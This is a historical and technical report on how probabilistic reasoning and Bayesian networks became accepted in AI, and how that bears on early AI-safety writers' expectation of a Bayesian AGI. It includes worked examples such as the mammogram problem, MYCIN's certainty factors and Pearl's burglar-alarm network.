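# Probabilistic AI in the 1990s and 2000s and the Expectation of a Bayesian AGI

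## What does it mean to expect a Bayesian AGI?

Bayesian artificial intelligence is an approach to designing and judging intelligent machines. A Bayesian system assigns a probability to each thing it is unsure of, revises those probabilities as it makes new observations, and chooses actions by considering how likely their possible results are and how good those results would be. The approach is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose 1763 essay contains the theorem used to revise the probabilities. Between about 1988 and 2010, it became a leading approach in mainstream AI, meaning the AI taught in standard textbooks and published at the main conferences.

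From about 2000, a small group of writers began to warn about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. The chief ones were Eliezer Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the staff of the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They described AGI much as AI textbooks described an intelligent system. Whether they took this description from the AI of their day or supplied it themselves depends partly on what calling a system "Bayesian" implies, which takes a little probability theory to explain.

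### Probability as frequency and as belief

People use "probability" for two different things. On the frequency view, the probability of a trait in a group is the share of the group that has it. The logician John Venn held in 1876 that the probability of a male birth is just the proportion of males among births (*Interpretations of Probability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). Frequencies have the advantage that anyone can count them, but they work poorly for single events. If someone tosses a coin exactly once, the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, even if the coin is fair, and a particular presidential election happens only once. The frequency view also requires choosing a group. A man who wants to know his chance of living to eighty may belong to the males, the non-smokers and the philosophy professors, and the share who reach eighty differs among these groups.

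On the other view, a probability is a degree of belief. Someone who believes to degree 0.3 that it will rain regards 30 cents as a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Bayesians take this view, which lets them assign a probability to an election result, a diagnosis or anything else that happens only once.

The usual argument that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability is about bets. Suppose a woman gives a 30% chance to party A winning an election, 30% to party B, and only 50% to one or the other winning. A bettor sells her a dollar ticket on each party at her own price of 30 cents, and buys from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if either party wins. He is now 10 cents ahead whatever the result, because if either party wins, the dollar he owes her cancels the dollar she owes him. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.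 A bettor can make one against a person exactly when her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Critics answer that a real person may have no exact price for a bet, only a range of prices.

Even if the argument succeeds, a person can be certain of something absurd without breaking any law of probability. One remedy is to check beliefs against how often they turn out to be right. In his *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky says a person should claim "98%" confidence only if they would expect to be wrong about twice in a hundred independent questions of equal difficulty. This match between stated confidence and actual success is called calibration.

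### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule specifies how a degree of belief should change given new evidence. The belief before the evidence is the prior, and the belief afterwards is the posterior. The standard teaching example appears in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995), which adapted it from earlier work by David Eddy. Among women of forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers, but also comes back positive for 9.6% of women without cancer. If a woman gets a positive result, how probable is it that she has breast cancer?

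Eddy found that 95 out of 100 physicians put the figure between 70% and 80%. The right answer is about 7.8%. Of 10,000 such women, 100 have cancer, and the test detects 80 of them. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. Because cancer is so rare in this group, false positives far outnumber true ones, and only 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive, or about 7.8%, have cancer.

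Bayes' rule puts the same sum into a formula. Write H for the hypothesis (she has cancer), D for the data (a positive test), and P(D | H) for the probability of D if H is true. Then:

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(D | H) + P(not H) × P(D | not H)]

With the numbers in place, this is 0.01 × 0.80 ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096), or 0.078.

The posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. If the same woman also tests positive on a second test, whose errors are independent of the first test's, her probability of having the disease rises from 7.8% to about 41%. The prior matters as much as the test. If the disease struck one woman in a million, a single positive result would raise the probability only to about one in 120,000.

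People's answers to Bayesian problems depend heavily on how the numbers are presented. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that 8% of physicians came close to the Bayesian answer when they saw probabilities, against 46% when they saw counts. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, so a reasoner can fail to apply Bayes' formula and still reach the answer another way.

### Utility and expected utility

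Beliefs alone do not settle what to do. For that, decision theorists add utility, a number that measures how much someone prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o if A) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Taking it keeps her dry but means carrying it, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and she should take the umbrella. Now suppose she minds the rain less, so that getting wet is worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and walking dry without it 8. She ranks the three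 outcomes in the same order and expects the same weather, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Her best choice therefore depends on how strongly she prefers one outcome to another, as well as on how she ranks them.

Utility is also different from money. Daniel Bernoulli observed in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper would be foolish to do the same, because an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many. The theory doesn't require people to be selfish either, since a person may give the highest utility to saving someone else's life.

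Mainstream AI borrowed its concept of a rational agent from economics. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. The Bayesian ideal is a rational agent that has unlimited computing power and always updates exactly by Bayes' rule.

A well-known argument holds that any sensible agent must look like this from outside. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 showed that if someone's preferences among gambles meet certain consistency conditions, then there are probabilities and utilities for which that person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The result concerns only choices and gives no reason to think that the person has those numbers in their head. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one can also represent the same choices without probabilities. The difference between behaving as if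 one maximised expected utility and actually computing it matters throughout the rest of this report.

### Standard, explanation and blueprint

"AGI will be Bayesian" can mean at least three things. The mildest is that Bayes' rule and expected utility are the standard for judging whether a machine reasons well. By this standard, a medical program should answer the mammogram question with "7.8%" rather than "75%", even if it contains nothing resembling the formula. Accepting the standard involves no prediction about how anyone will build an AGI. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but lists four major challenges to it: infinite values, goods that nobody can rank against each other, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

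On the second reading, a mind works because it approximates Bayesian reasoning, and only to the extent that it does. Yudkowsky argued for this at length on his blog. In *Beautiful Probability* he compares exact Bayesian reasoning to the Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine that no real engine running between the same two temperatures can beat. Nobody can power a car with a Carnot engine, but the theory still explains how well real engines perform. He writes that any practical shortcut in reasoning "works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation". His example is linear regression, the ordinary method of fitting a straight line to data. A statistician can use it without thinking about Bayes, yet it gives the same line as a Bayesian calculation that assumes bell-shaped errors and starts with no preference among the possible lines.

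*Searching for Bayes-Structure*, from February 2008, extends the claim to every possible mind. Yudkowsky considers a mind that starts with no information about some part of the world and later has ten bits, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. He argues that in between, the mind must have met evidence and moved at least some of its beliefs in the direction that Bayes' rule requires. Otherwise the match between mind and world would have come from nowhere, which he holds would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

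In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Searching for Bayes-Structure*, one reader pointed out that evolution could give an animal true beliefs that it never inferred from anything. Another replied that natural selection is itself a kind of Bayesian updating, with gene frequencies in the role of the probabilities. That reply saves the claim that every successful mind has some Bayesian structure, but if selection over millions of years counts as Bayesian, the claim rules out very few designs, and an engineer who accepts it learns little about what an AGI would look like. Yudkowsky concedes part of this, saying that knowing *that* a process is Bayesian is of little help to someone who can't see *how*. A third reader noted that a wrong prior can make a perfectly Bayesian program produce garbage, so even if every successful mind has some Bayesian structure, that structure does not guarantee success.

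Read as a blueprint, the sentence means that the builders of AGI will write a program that uses explicit probabilities and an explicit utility function to choose its actions. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, John Wentworth (2024) says he thinks most people imagine a system that lists every possible state of the world with a probability for each, applies Bayes' rule to the whole list after every new observation, and calculates the utility of each action in each state. Taken literally, this is infeasible, because a world with only a hundred yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible states. A serious blueprint therefore needs a compact way to store the probabilities, such as a Bayesian network, which is a graph that records which uncertain quantities depend directly on which others.

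One can accept the standard and reject the blueprint. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage give a good example, though they didn't mean it to settle anything about AI. They imagine an old physician in a society without writing. Over her life she has seen ten people with a certain disease, eight of whom had a telltale symptom, and 990 people without the disease, 95 of whom had the symptom too. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs to remember only the 8 and the 95 to work out that the chance of disease is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. Her answer is exactly right by the Bayesian standard, and a believer in the explanation will add that it is right because her tally is Bayes' rule in another form. But she doesn't follow the blueprint, since she stores no prior, applies no formula, and can forget how common the disease is.

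An AGI might be like her. A machine with no stored probabilities and no utility function would refute the blueprint without affecting the standard. Whether the explanation survived would depend on how loosely one used the word "approximates".

### Where the picture came from

Two explanations could account for the early safety writers' picture. They may have extrapolated from mainstream AI, where researchers described intelligent systems as rational agents, by asking what would happen if such an agent became very capable. If so, their picture was a reasonable forecast from the best theory available, and any faults in it were largely the field's. Alternatively, the picture may have been peculiar to their own community, a product of its reading and enthusiasm for Bayes that only happened to resemble what the textbooks taught. The truth could also be a mixture of the two.

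A writer who described a Bayesian AGI before probability became standard in AI textbooks cannot have taken the idea from them. A later writer could have, but the dates alone don't prove it, because the writer may have ignored the textbooks.

Citations show which sources a writer had at hand, but an academic citation doesn't always show the influence of the AI research of the time. Yudkowsky's introduction to Bayes' rule, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* on the site Read the Sequences, uses the mammogram case and credits Eddy, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, and a 1978 study by Casscells and colleagues. This is mainstream research on how doctors and students judge probabilities, not AI research. *Beautiful Probability* draws on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability theory as a form of logic, and on David MacKay's 2003 textbook on information theory, inference and learning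 algorithms, the only one of these sources that comes close to AI.

A further test is whether mainstream researchers described the same kind of agent when they wrote about machines with general intelligence. If people with no tie to the Singularity Institute imagined the same agent, there is less need to explain the expectation by a special cause inside one community. However, the comparison has to be made separately for each meaning of the expectation. A textbook that judges programs by expected utility is a source for that standard, but it does not show that mainstream researchers believed all minds work through hidden Bayesian structure, or that they expected someone to write down an AGI's utility function.

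Some parts of the picture may have no mainstream source. Yudkowsky warns in the *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* that its reasoning is not the consensus of Bayesian researchers, so some of these parts may be found there. The argument from thermodynamics is another candidate. If the case for danger holds without these parts, we can still say that the early safety writers extrapolated from the AI of their time and added a few ideas of their own. If the case fails without them, the writers were relying on something they had not found in that AI.

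## How did probability become respectable in AI?

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who wanted to build intelligent programs out of formal logic, considered attaching a probability to every sentence that a program believed. They decided against it for two reasons. It was unclear what number would match how strongly people believe a general statement such as "every bird has a mother", and people do not ordinarily have the information needed to set the numbers. They accepted that programs would eventually have to reason about the probabilities of events, but they thought that a system that required a number for everything would be unable to use what people know.

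The worry about missing numbers had some basis in arithmetic. A patient may have any combination of diseases, so ten diseases allow 1,024 diagnoses. A fully general Bayesian program needs a prior probability for each diagnosis and the probability of every combination of symptoms given that diagnosis. With twenty symptoms, that comes to more than a billion numbers, by the formula in Henrion, Breese and Horvitz's *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* (1991). The medical programs of the 1960s and early 1970s avoided this problem by assuming that each patient had exactly one disease, and that once the disease was known, one symptom gave no further information about another. In this example, those assumptions reduce the number of probabilities needed to 209.

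Critics called this scheme "Idiot's Bayes", because symptoms often do go together. It still worked surprisingly well. A program by de Dombal and his colleagues correctly diagnosed over 90% of cases of acute abdominal pain, compared with 65% to 80% for expert physicians. But enthusiasm faded in the early 1970s, which Henrion and colleagues attributed to poor user interfaces, the unrealistic assumptions, and the mismatch between a formula and the way doctors explain a diagnosis.

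### MYCIN and certainty factors

AI researchers turned instead to expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as a list of if-then rules. The best known was MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and was developed at Stanford in the 1970s by Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and others. Its medical experts rarely gave rules that always held. They said that an observation "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion. MYCIN's developers first planned to express this uncertainty as probabilities and combine them by Bayes' rule, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of their 1984 book on the project.

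An expert's reaction to his own numbers was one of the things that put them off. He agreed that if an organism had certain features under the microscope, the probability that it was *Streptococcus* was 0.7. But he balked at the implication that, given the same features, the probability that it was something else was 0.3. He felt he had offered evidence for *Streptococcus* and none against it.

MYCIN therefore used certainty factors. A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. Positive numbers raise the belief, negative numbers lower it, and 0 leaves it alone. When two pieces of evidence both support a hypothesis, MYCIN combined them like this:

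CF(both) = CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁ × CF₂

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 combine to give 0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5), or 0.8. The first piece of evidence leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty, and the second closes half of that gap. The order of the evidence makes no difference. When one rule's conclusion was the next rule's condition, MYCIN multiplied the factors.

The scheme needed no priors and only one number per rule, and MYCIN's developers report that the program made generally excellent decisions. When the philosopher Patrick Suppes asked them whether they were modelling how physicians do think or ought to think, they answered that they were doing neither. They wanted a program that performed well and that doctors could follow.

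The combination rule goes wrong when pieces of evidence share a source. Heckerman's encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model* uses an example from Max Henrion about the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspapers all report thousands of deaths, but every report turns out to come from the same telephone interview. If the television report has a certainty factor of 0.6 and the newspaper report 0.5, the rule gives 0.8, as it would if two reporters had counted the dead separately. But the newspaper has only repeated the interview, so the combined factor should stay close to 0.6.

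Certainty factors also pass belief along a chain of rules regardless of its source. In another of Heckerman's examples, two neighbours phone Mr. Holmes to say his burglar alarm is ringing. Their calls give the alarm a factor of 0.95 and a burglary 0.94. Holmes then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake, which can set off the alarm. This makes it more certain that the alarm rang, so the rules raise the factor for a burglary to about 0.99. But Holmes would become less worried, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Someone could add a rule that an earthquake counts against burglary, but the program would then apply it even when nobody had heard an alarm. The only complete fix within the system is to write a separate rule for every combination of observations, which brings back the huge number of values that the rules were meant to avoid.

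### The other rivals

Dempster-Shafer theory, named after the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, lets a person assign belief to a *set* of possibilities without dividing it among the members. A laboratory test might support "one of these four organisms" to degree 0.7 and leave 0.3 uncommitted. The strongest argument for the theory is that it separates ignorance from balanced evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and someone who has tossed it a thousand times may both give heads a probability of one half, but only the second has evidence. The theory also makes sense of MYCIN's reluctant expert, who can support *Streptococcus* to degree 0.7 and its absence to degree 0. MYCIN's developers took a serious interest in the theory and saw parts of their own scheme as special cases of it. Two independent supports of 0.6 and 0.5 for the same hypothesis again combine to 0.8,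 so the theory prevents the Chernobyl mistake only if someone notices that the reports are not independent.

Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh developed from his theory of fuzzy sets, is about vagueness. MYCIN prompted doctors to say whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate". A doctor may know the dose to the milligram and still think that "adequate" is only partly true of it. No further fact about the patient's past would settle the question, so it is hard to see what a probability would measure here. This is the best argument for fuzzy logic, and it would hold even if probabilities were easy to calculate.

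Nonmonotonic logic stays closer to ordinary logic but lets new information cancel an old conclusion. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", a program concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin. McCarthy and Hayes had seen the need for something like this in 1969. If a man looks up a friend's number and dials it, he will normally reach his friend, unless the page is torn out, the friend is suddenly taken ill, the telephone system is down, or something else goes wrong. Nobody can list all the exceptions, let alone estimate how often each one happens, but a default rule lets a program act sensibly without that information.

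These theories are partly answers to different questions. In their 1985 workshop paper *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise and Henrion point out that Bayesian probability measures belief in a hypothesis, fuzzy sets measure the vagueness of words, and Dempster-Shafer theory measures how far the evidence supports a claim. They add that most researchers working on rule-based systems had not yet found probability very appealing.

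### Cheeseman's defence

Peter Cheeseman, a researcher at SRI International, thought this was entirely mistaken. He argued in *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985), a paper presented at the main international AI conference, that the new schemes were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". He thought most of the objections came from treating probabilities as frequencies. For example, a doctor may never have seen another patient with the same combination of symptoms, but that prevents the doctor from assigning a probability only if probabilities have to come from counting earlier cases.

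Cheeseman still had to explain where the numbers come from, a question that had troubled McCarthy and Hayes. He used the principle of maximum entropy, which he took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. It is a rule for choosing, among all the probabilities that fit the known facts, those that spread the remaining uncertainty as evenly as possible. A person who knows that a die is loaded, but not which way, should give a six a probability of 1/6, the same as for a fair die, but she expects to revise the probability for the loaded die after watching some throws.

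This answer is weaker than he made it sound, because spreading belief evenly requires first deciding what to spread it over. In Cheeseman's example, a ship is lost in the Atlantic. If every square mile is equally likely, latitudes where the ocean is wider are more likely than others, so belief can't be spread evenly over both square miles and latitudes. He argued that knowledge of the problem usually settles the choice, but conceded that nothing replaces careful analysis in complex cases. Maximum entropy doesn't prevent the Chernobyl mistake either. A program given only the reliability of each report will treat the reports as independent. But once someone adds information about the telephone interview, probability theory can represent the connection between the reports, which a list of separate certainty factors can't.

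Cheeseman's best argument explained why an expert who gave *Streptococcus* a probability of 0.7 was reluctant to give 0.3 to everything else. Suppose that before any tests the probability of *Streptococcus* is 0.01. The evidence raises it to 0.7, and so lowers the probability of everything else from 0.99 to 0.3. The 0.3 therefore reflects a large drop in belief, and the expert was uneasy only because nobody had shown him the initial probabilities.

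Shafer complained that a single number cannot show how much evidence lies behind it, and Cheeseman replied with the example of a black box that prints digits. Before the box prints anything, a sensible observer assigns a probability of 0.1 to the first digit being a 7. After 10,000 digits with no pattern, she still assigns 0.1 to the next digit being a 7, but she expects further digits to change her estimate much less. She can record this as a spread around the 0.1, which is large at first and about 0.003 at the end. The spread affects her choice only if she can gather more evidence before betting. This answers the objection for anyone willing to start with a probability, but Shafer's point was that a person with no evidence may have no good reason to start with one.

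Cheeseman's reply to fuzzy logic is less convincing. He proposed that an object belongs to a vague category to the degree that its features are what one would expect of a member. In a companion paper, *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), he argued that fuzzy methods use the same representation as probabilistic ones and include similar calculations. But similar calculations can be about different things, and the doctor who knows the exact dose is not trying to predict any feature of it.

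### Is probability the only consistent calculus?

Cheeseman's boldest argument was that nothing else *could* work. He took it from a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which starts with plausibility in general and tries to show that it must obey the laws of probability. In Cheeseman's version, the conditions are:

- a single real number can represent how plausible a statement is;
- the two ends of the scale agree with logical truth and falsehood;
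- a small rise in the plausibility of a statement means a small fall in that of its negation;
- the order of the calculation makes no difference to the answer;
- the reasoner uses all the available evidence where possible;
- equivalent problems get the same answer.

The main step concerns "and". Suppose the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. Write this dependence as a function F. One can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C" by grouping A with B first, or B with C first, and the two routes must agree:

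F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

If F is smooth and increasing, it must be ordinary multiplication or the same operation on a different scale, much as Fahrenheit and Celsius are different scales for temperature. After rescaling, this is the multiplication rule of probability. A similar argument about "not" shows that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and Bayes' rule follows. Cheeseman concluded that any scheme that represents plausibility with one real number either is equivalent to probability or breaks one of the conditions.

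The main objection is to the first condition. Shafer did not accept that one number is enough, so a proof that assumes it cannot refute him. Cheeseman said that probabilities of probabilities could capture theories with more than one number, but Cox's theorem does not establish this. The theorem also does not apply to fuzzy logic if degrees of vagueness were never meant to be degrees of plausibility. For anyone who accepts the conditions, the theorem does rule out a scheme that represents belief with one number but does not follow the rules of probability.

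The Dutch book argument from the previous section reaches the same conclusion through betting. It assumes that a person has an exact price for each bet, will buy or sell at that price, and will accept together any bets that she would accept one at a time. It also assumes the stakes are small enough that each extra dollar is worth the same to her.

A person can avoid the loss by declining to name one price at which she would both buy and sell a ticket. Suppose the woman in the earlier election example will pay at most 20 cents for a dollar ticket on either party, and will sell a ticket on the two parties together for no less than 50. If the bettor repeats his trick, he collects 40 cents from her, pays her 50, and loses 10. She is safe from this scheme without having a single probability for either party. The argument also applies only to beliefs held at one time. To show that she must *revise*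 them by Bayes' rule, one has to consider bets made before and after the evidence arrives, and assume that she chooses her rule for revising in advance.

AI researchers in the 1980s were already arguing that probability was the only consistent calculus of belief. Cheeseman argued this from Cox's theorem in 1985 and concluded that "no other representation or calculus is necessary for reasoning under uncertainty". Daniel Hunter wrote in *Uncertain Reasoning Using Maximum Entropy Inference* (1985) that fuzzy logic and other rivals to probability faced a "formidable challenge" from the work of Bruno de Finetti, the Italian statistician who had developed the betting argument. The British statistician Dennis Lindley argued in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) that probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, and challenged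 his opponents to name anything their methods could do that probability could not do better. Safety writers who later said that a reasoner must be either Bayesian or inconsistent were repeating an argument that had been in the AI literature for years.

Cheeseman called probability the standard for good reasoning, and he also thought engineers could build an artificial reasoner on its laws and a few additional principles. This is close to what the previous section called a blueprint. The reasoner would imagine a sample of scenarios rather than list every possible state of the world. For example, to judge whether a person will walk into its work area, a robot would imagine some scenarios, use logic to fill them in, and weigh those in which the person appears against the rest.

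### The 1985 workshop

Cheeseman was speaking for a minority. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, later wrote that around 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence had voted that probability was "in no way relevant" to AI, and that a protest group then formed. The blog post *Funny AI history fact* (2007) reproduces the story, which may be exaggerated. In a comment there, Tod Levitt, who contributed to the first workshop, says only that Cheeseman and John Lemmer started it as an offshoot of the association's meeting. According to the computer scientist Simon Parsons, the founders wanted a workshop because they felt that their views on probability were not getting a fair hearing. He says this was because most of the field believed that probabilistic methods needed too much computation and too much data for realistic problems.

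The first workshop on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence took place in Los Angeles on 10–12 July 1985. Not all the contributors were convinced that AI should rely on probability. The bibliography site rankdblp lists 37 papers from the proceedings, including Zadeh's "negative view" of whether probability was sufficient for AI. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence*, Shafer presented Bayesian theory and his own theory of belief functions as two theories of the same subject, and traced belief functions back to the seventeenth century. In *Implementing Probabilistic Reasoning*, Ginsberg wrote that he suspected Bayesianism was "too naïve", because prior probabilities were not available, and invited its defenders to prove him wrong.

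David Heckerman, then at Stanford's medical school, wrote the most damaging paper on certainty factors, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*. He began with the definition that MYCIN's creators had given, in which the factor for supporting evidence was the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removed. For a hypothesis with a prior of 0.4, one piece of evidence with a factor of 0.7 and another with −0.5, the definition gives a final probability of 0.41 if the favourable evidence comes first and 0.76 if it comes last. The definition therefore contradicted their own requirement that order should not matter.

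Heckerman then dropped the definition, kept the requirements, and looked for probabilistic quantities that satisfied them. They all turned out to depend on the likelihood ratio, written λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. One version reproduces MYCIN's combination rule exactly. For supporting evidence it is:

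CF = (λ − 1) ÷ λ

A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios of independent pieces of evidence, which gives 5, or a factor of 0.8. MYCIN's rule for combining two supporting pieces of evidence gives the same factor, because it is equivalent to Bayes' rule under this correspondence.

The translation showed that the rule, which multiplies the ratios, is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This almost never holds with three or more competing diseases, because "not this disease" covers other diseases with different symptoms. Heckerman observes that certainty factors therefore need stronger assumptions than Idiot's Bayes, whose assumptions they were designed to avoid. The probability that corresponds to a certainty factor also depends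 on the disease's prior. A factor of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 83% if the prior is 50%, but only about 5% if the prior is 1%. MYCIN ranked infections by their factors, so it in effect treated rare and common ones as equally likely to begin with.

Heckerman claimed only that his result supported the view that probability is *sufficient* for reasoning under uncertainty, and it does, at least for MYCIN's way of combining evidence. He also found that MYCIN's rule for chains of inference had no probabilistic interpretation, and he recommended replacing it.

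### Pearl's search for a Bayesian scheme

Engineers still needed a practical way to avoid the bad assumptions hidden in certainty factors. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had been looking for one since the late 1970s. His first graduate student, Edward Purcell, remembers that builders of early expert systems dismissed probabilities because they thought they would need exponentially many. But as Nilsson recounts in *Questions and Answers*, Pearl noticed that everyday plausible reasoning keeps agreeing with the laws of probability, and took this as a sign that human intuition performs some crude probabilistic calculation. If people do it so quickly, he reasoned, the computational difficulty cannot be fundamental, and the right simplifying assumptions should remove it. Pearl was using a Bayesian *explanation* of human thought as a guide to engineering.

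Pearl got the idea for his method from a paper on reading by the psychologist David Rumelhart. A reader uses the letters to work out the word and the sentence, and uses the expected sentence to work out unclear letters, so information flows both ways at once. Bayesian reasoning naturally works in both directions too, from a disease to the symptoms it would cause or from the symptoms back to the disease. Neither MYCIN's certainty factors nor PROSPECTOR, a program for finding mineral deposits that used a rough version of Bayes' rule, could do this as well. Pearl set out to get the same two-way flow in what he called a "pure" Bayesian framework.

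Pearl pictured a graph in which each link carries messages between two neighbouring quantities. The messages reaching a quantity would update its probability, so no central program would have to hold the full table of billions of numbers. As he worked on this, he came to see conditional independence as the key. The early medical programs had assumed the same independence everywhere, whether or not it was true. Pearl wanted a graph in which an expert could include only the real connections. Purcell recalls that Pearl asked him in 1985 whether he preferred "Bayes net" or "Bayesian network", and that he chose the second because it sounded more poetic.

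*Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (Pearl, 1988) set out the resulting theory at book length and offered a single probabilistic view of Dempster-Shafer theory, nonmonotonic logic and other rivals. It probably helped the probabilists more than the consistency arguments had, since Ramsey's betting argument dated from 1926, and MYCIN's developers had known about Bayes' rule but left it aside because they could not see how to use it. Pearl himself thought networks were accepted in practical systems because they had been turned into exact mathematical objects. Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's creators, concluded with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that these networks overcame many of the limitations of certainty factors. In 1991, however, Henrion and colleagues reported that many AI researchers still thought decision theory was hopelessly intractable and not expressive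 enough to represent what people know.

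## How does a Bayesian network work, and where does it break down?

A Bayesian network needs far fewer probabilities than a full table because it records only direct influences. Each node stands for an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. A node's parents are the nodes whose arrows point to it, and each node has a small table with the probabilities of its possible values for every combination of its parents' values.

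To find the probability of a complete state of the world, one multiplies together one entry from each table:

P(x₁, ..., xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of X₁) × ... × P(xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The joint distribution gives the probability of every complete state, and it can be used to answer any question about the quantities in it. By the rules of probability, any joint distribution can be written as a product of the probabilities of each quantity given all the quantities before it in some order. The network makes these factors smaller by assuming that, once the values of a node's parents are known, the other earlier quantities provide no more information about it. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

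### Burglars and earthquakes

The standard example comes from Judea Pearl and appears in Russell and Norvig's *Probabilistic Reasoning* (2003), a chapter of their textbook on AI. A homeowner has a burglar alarm that minor earthquakes occasionally set off. Two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to call her at work if they hear it. John sometimes mistakes his telephone's ring for the alarm, and Mary sometimes misses the alarm because she plays loud music. In the network, Burglary and Earthquake are the parents of Alarm, and Alarm is the only parent of each neighbour's call.

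| Event | Circumstances | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | any | 0.001 |
| Earthquake | any | 0.002 |
| Alarm | burglary and earthquake | 0.95 |
| Alarm | burglary only | 0.94 |
| Alarm | earthquake only | 0.29 |
| Alarm | neither | 0.001 |
| John calls | alarm | 0.90 |
| John calls | no alarm | 0.05 |
| Mary calls | alarm | 0.70 |
| Mary calls | no alarm | 0.01 |

These ten numbers replace the 31 that a full table of joint probabilities would need. Five yes-or-no quantities have 32 joint states, and the last probability follows from the others because they all add up to 1. The difference grows quickly with size. With thirty such quantities and five parents for each, the network needs 960 numbers and the full table needs more than a billion.

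Suppose both neighbours call. If the alarm is ringing, the probability of two calls is 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63, and if it isn't, 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. Averaging over whether the alarm rang and whether there was an earthquake, two calls have a probability of 0.592 if there is a burglary and 0.00149 if there is none. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(burglary | both call) = 0.001 × 0.592 ÷ (0.001 × 0.592 + 0.999 × 0.00149) = 0.284

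The calls have raised the probability of a burglary from 0.1% to about 28%. John's call alone would have raised it only to 1.6%, because he calls by mistake so often.

Now the homeowner hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. Two calls are still more probable with a burglary (0.599) than without one (0.183), but the difference is much smaller than before, since the earthquake could have set off the alarm by itself. The probability of a burglary falls to 0.001 × 0.599 ÷ (0.001 × 0.599 + 0.999 × 0.183), or about 0.3%. This effect is called explaining away. The network needs no extra rule to handle it correctly, unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, which gave the wrong result in the similar case of Mr. Holmes, because Alarm's table already covers the two causes jointly.

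The graph also shows which facts are relevant to which. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent until someone learns something about the alarm, and then evidence for one counts against the other. John's call raises the probability of Mary's from 1.2% to 4%, but it makes no difference to someone who already knows whether the alarm rang. In general, a node is independent of everything else in the network given its Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. The other parents have to be included because of explaining away.

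All this depends on the graph's assumptions that John and Mary don't talk to each other before calling and don't notice the earthquake themselves. Russell and Norvig point out that neighbours who felt the ground shake might not bother to call. An arrow from Earthquake to each call would allow for this, but the builder would have more numbers to fill in and has to decide whether the gain in accuracy is worth the extra work.

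The direction of the arrows also affects how many numbers a network needs and how easy they are to estimate. A network built by working back from the neighbours' calls to the causes may need 13 numbers, or all 31 in the worst order. Many of these are hard to estimate, such as the probability of an earthquake given an alarm and no burglary. Nilsson considers Pearl's key insight to be that arrows drawn from causes to effects automatically encode the independence that keeps the tables small. Experts also find it easier to supply numbers in this direction. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that physicians prefer judging the probability of a symptom given a disease to judging the probability of a disease given a symptom.

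### Passing messages through a tree

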